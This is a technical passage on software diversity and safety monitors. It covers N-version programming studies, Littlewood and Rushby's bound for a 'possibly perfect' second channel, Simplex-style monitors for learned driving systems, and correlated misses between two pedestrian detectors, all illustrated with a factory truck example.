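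Some of the students had made the same mistake without any contact with each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. At least two considered only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these errors, and the students had trouble with the same parts of the problem because those parts were hard.

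The experiment covered one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of outside experience. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which called claims of ultra-high reliability for the method "unproven hypotheses" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor). One experiment is enough to show that independence can't be assumed, but it can't show how much dependence to expect in other programs.

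### How much voting still helps

In 1997 Hatton used the same data to argue for using several versions of a program. According to Daniels and Tudor, Hatton calculated that a majority vote of three programs was on average five to nine times as reliable as one program typical of the state of the art. That gain is far smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently, but Hatton thought it worth paying for when failures are expensive.

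Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, examined whether such a gain would hold for better programs. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on average on 7.0×10⁻⁴ of tests and a vote of three programs on 3.7×10⁻⁵, a 19-fold gain, compared with about 640-fold if failures had been independent. When Littlewood and his colleagues left out the worst programs to imitate better development, the gain fell at first and then mostly rose.

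A second experiment, with 20 programs and six combinations of simulated sensor failures, showed the opposite pattern. The gain was 64-fold in a condition where a single program failed on 6.4×10⁻³ of inputs, but only about twofold where it failed on 3.8×10⁻⁵. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that dependence can rise or fall as programs improve, and that which will happen is very difficult to predict. A designer therefore has little basis for assuming a tenfold gain from two good programs.

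Cost used to be the other objection to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models write programs so cheaply. Producing 27 versions is now easy, but if one model writes them all, they seem likely to have faults in the same hard parts of a problem, much as the students' versions did.

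Aviation regulators have disagreed about whether to ask for different programs, known as dissimilar software. Daniels and Tudor reported in 2022 that Europe's EASA was promoting it, that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a different view, and that the two were trying to harmonise their positions. EASA said that it required independence but did not mandate dissimilar software. Daniels and Tudor, who criticise EASA's position, argue that it is not supported by the three studies of diversity cited in the withdrawn paper behind it. They also note that two teams working from the same requirements will both build in any mistake the requirements contain.

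The best evidence for EASA's position is Airbus's service record. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that Airbus flight controls with diverse software have flown a very large number of hours, apparently without a critical failure where Airbus used diversity. The 2008 accident of an A330 near Learmonth, Australia, was caused by a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from sensor data, but that software had no diverse backup. The record is a good reason to use diversity as an extra precaution, but it doesn't provide a number to use in a safety calculation, because it doesn't show how often one program failed and the other compensated.

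### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. They pair a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, with a channel B so simple that it may have no dangerous design fault. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. They based this design on the Sizewell B reactor, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and the secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler.

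They call channel B "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail dangerously because of its design, however long it runs. The argument then has four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails on this demand *and* B is imperfect, which is pA × pB.

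Here pA is the probability that A fails on a demand, and pB is the probability that B is imperfect.

The probability that two channels both fail is usually not the product of their failure probabilities, because the same demands tend to be difficult for both. Suppose both channels are person-detectors. If the first one misses somebody, that person is probably hard to detect, so the second is more likely to miss them too. The probability of a joint failure is therefore the product plus a covariance, which measures how far the demands that are difficult for one channel are also difficult for the other. Assessors almost never know this covariance.

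Channel B's design was either perfect or imperfect when the truck left the factory, regardless of who is in the aisle now. An assessor who knows pA and pB therefore learns nothing about B's design from A's failure on a given demand, and the covariance is zero.

In practice assessors don't know pA and pB, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing because somebody misunderstood the requirements, the people who designed B may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into a separate term C and assume that both channels always fail if one is present:

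probability of system failure ≤ C + PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's estimates of the two probabilities. The paper suggests a C of 10⁻⁵, in line with the limits that British assessors put on claims, although it says a value as low as 10⁻⁷ could be plausible.

A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, works through a case where C = 10⁻⁵ and PA and PB are both 10⁻³, which gives 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶, or 1.1×10⁻⁵. Demonstrating that figure for one complex program by testing alone would take about 270,000 failure-free demands, compared with 3,000 to support 10⁻³ for channel A. C contributes ten elevenths of the total, and reducing PA or PB tenfold would lower it only to 1.01×10⁻⁵, so the requirements and any shared parts deserve most of the remaining effort.

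In the factory truck's fenced aisle, channel A consists of the camera, detector, controller and ordinary brake, and channel B is a laser scanner with its own brake. If the detector fails to stop the truck as often as it misses people in test images, channel A fails on about 2.4×10⁻³ of demands. With C at 10⁻⁵, an assessor who is 90 percent sure that the laser stop has no dangerous design fault gets a bound of 2.5×10⁻⁴, half of the permitted 5×10⁻⁴. One who is 99 percent sure gets 3.4×10⁻⁵. (Littlewood and Rushby leave out broken hardware. A laser stop that is out of order on one demand in 1,000 would add only 2.4×10⁻⁶.)

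This claim is much easier to support than any the detector's developers could make about the detector alone. But the result averages over the assessor's doubt about whether the laser stop has a design fault. If it has one, every truck has the same fault, and in the worst case the whole fleet fails as often as channel A does.

An assessor would estimate PB from a formal specification, a proof that the design meets it, and tests without a failure. The textbook chapter suggests that an assessor could reach about 10⁻³ this way, but that figure is a judgement, and a single test failure would invalidate it. Littlewood and Rushby would then require the developers to replace the whole channel, because correcting the fault does not restore the claim.

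In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood extend the argument to systems that work continuously, such as fly-by-wire controls. They consider only failures to finish a computation in time. Channel A runs all the software, and its developers measure how long each task takes. Channel B runs only the critical tasks, under a much simpler scheme whose timing they can prove. The bound is A's failure rate per hour multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

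The same product applies to a laser stop on the open factory floor, where 40 people an hour cross the truck's path. If the detector fails on one encounter in 10,000, channel A fails 4×10⁻³ times an hour. A laser stop with a PB of 10⁻³ lowers this to 4×10⁻⁶, which is only SIL 1. For SIL 3, the detector must fail at most once in 400,000 encounters. Testers could show this with 1.2 million staged approaches, which would take a little over two years at one a minute. Without the laser stop, testing the detector to SIL 3 would take 2,300 years. Failures from shared causes would also have to stay well below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

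### Simple monitors for learned controllers

Engineers have used this kind of pairing in control software since long before neural networks could drive. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple one that engineers can verify monitors it and takes over when the system nears the limits of safe operation. A simple monitor is conservative and intervenes too often.

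Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce these interventions in a self-driving car without losing the guarantee. The learned system drives, using cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The monitor uses only the lidar data and a geometric method with no learned parts. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ k × x + b

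where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. Low obstacles therefore become certain to be detected only at short range, and this sets the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. On the truck, a mechanic lying on the floor would lower that speed, but the mechanic's clothes and posture would matter only through height.

In an earlier version of the design, the monitor could only trigger a full stop. The new version adds communication in both directions. The monitor can send the obstacle's location to the learned planner so that the planner can steer around it, and it checks the new plan before accepting it. The monitor also uses the learned system's estimate of the lane markings to choose its response. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles it classifies as irrelevant.

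Safety engineers normally forbid a monitor to rely on what it monitors. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor checking an obstacle detector may use a learned output if no chain of computation links that output to the detector. The monitor may not use anything that feeds into the detector, because one error there could make both miss an obstacle.

The design was tested in simulation by making the learned system overlook a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each arrangement. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, and both versions of the monitor always stopped the car. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car finished its route in one run out of ten with the old monitor and in seven with the new one. In a different simulator, where the planner could respond to the monitor's warnings, the car finished 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its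 lane.

Ten runs without a crash are weak evidence by themselves, since they are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. The guarantee comes from the proof, which assumes that the sensors work, the lane estimate is right, and the obstacles stand still or move away. People crossing a factory floor violate the last assumption, and Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

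The lane estimate is the weakest part. It uses the same camera and lidar data as the obstacle detector, so low sun could plausibly spoil both at once, even if the two have no computational link. The detector might then miss an obstacle while the monitor places it in the wrong lane and does not brake for it. Bansal and colleagues show that their design is riskier than the old one in this case, though no worse than having no monitor. They exclude this case from the guarantees of both designs.

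Another 2026 design does not rely on independent failures. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* deals with small networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The right advice already exists in tables, but a full table needs at least 4 gigabytes, too much for current aircraft computers, so the networks compress it. Because the tables are finite, the developers can check every entry and build a "safety net" that lists each one the networks get wrong, with the right answer. In operation, the system looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

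The networks for turning advice are right on 99.65 percent of table entries, and those for climbing and descending are right on 97.77 percent. The second group's errors, about 800,000 of them, must still be stored and take up 99.4 percent of that system's 223 megabytes. With the stored errors corrected, the combined system agrees with the tables on every entry. The developers built the second channel to be right exactly where the first is wrong, so the two do not fail independently.

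The guarantee holds only at the points in the table. Between them, the system uses the nearest point, while the original tables blend neighbouring values. The tables are also simplified. A realistic one for turning advice would have about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the problem, instead of 53,792. If the table contains bad advice, the safety net reproduces it. The truck's detector can't use this method because nobody has a table of right answers for camera images.

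### Two learned components

A designer might instead add a second person-detector with a different network. Bansal and colleagues warn that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults in learned components, though they do not measure the effect. There are two good reasons to expect such faults. If both networks learned from pictures of people walking upright, neither has had much chance to learn what a person lying down looks like. Some people are also hard for any camera system to see because they are half hidden or badly lit. In Feifel and colleagues' comparison of pedestrian detectors, all nine with available figures did much worse on partly hidden people.

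Suppose two such detectors each miss 10 percent of visible people and 40 percent of half-hidden ones, and one person in five is half hidden. Each detector misses 16 percent overall, so independence predicts that both miss 2.6 percent. The actual figure is

0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 4 percent

and that still assumes that the detectors fail independently within each group.

The effect is far stronger when misses are rare and concentrated. For example, suppose 0.4 percent of the people in front of the truck are lying down, and each detector misses half of them and nobody else. Each detector then has a miss rate of 0.2 percent, and independence predicts a joint miss rate of 4×10⁻⁶. But if the detectors' misses are independent only among the people lying down, both detectors miss a quarter of that group. That is 10⁻³ of everyone, which is 250 times the prediction and only half the miss rate of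 a single detector.

A monitor that compares pictures with the training data can fail on the same pictures as the detector it monitors. Such monitors barely helped the detector that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, but a monitor trained on the detector's successes and failures helped a lot. A second learned component seems to help more when its developers design it to catch the first one's mistakes.

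### When the monitor must recognise a person

The laser stop is simple because it only has to detect that something is there. That isn't enough if the truck has to drive up to some objects and stay away from others. To pick up a pallet, the truck must come within a few centimetres of it, so the designer has to shrink or switch off the laser's protective zone for that approach. If somebody is crouching beside the pallet, the monitor must tell a person from a load, and nobody can write that rule by hand. The lidar monitor in Synergistic Simplex has the same limit, because its guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is.

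Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple monitor is enough again. They can fence off the place where trucks collect pallets, or limit the trucks to a speed at which a contact bumper can stop them without injury. Where neither is possible, the second channel has to be another learned component. That component cannot plausibly be perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby's product does not apply.

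Developers can still measure how much the second detector helps by running it on the first detector's misses and estimating the share that it also misses. The truck's detector missed 20 of the 10,000 people in its test images. If the second detector finds all 20, the developers can say with 95 percent confidence that it would miss fewer than 14 percent of such people, which means that adding it cuts misses at least sevenfold. To support a claim of a hundredfold reduction, the second detector would have to find all of about 300 people the first one missed, and collecting that many misses would require test images with about 150,000 marked people. The result applies only to the kinds of people in the test images, so if no image shows a mechanic on the floor, both detectors may still miss one.
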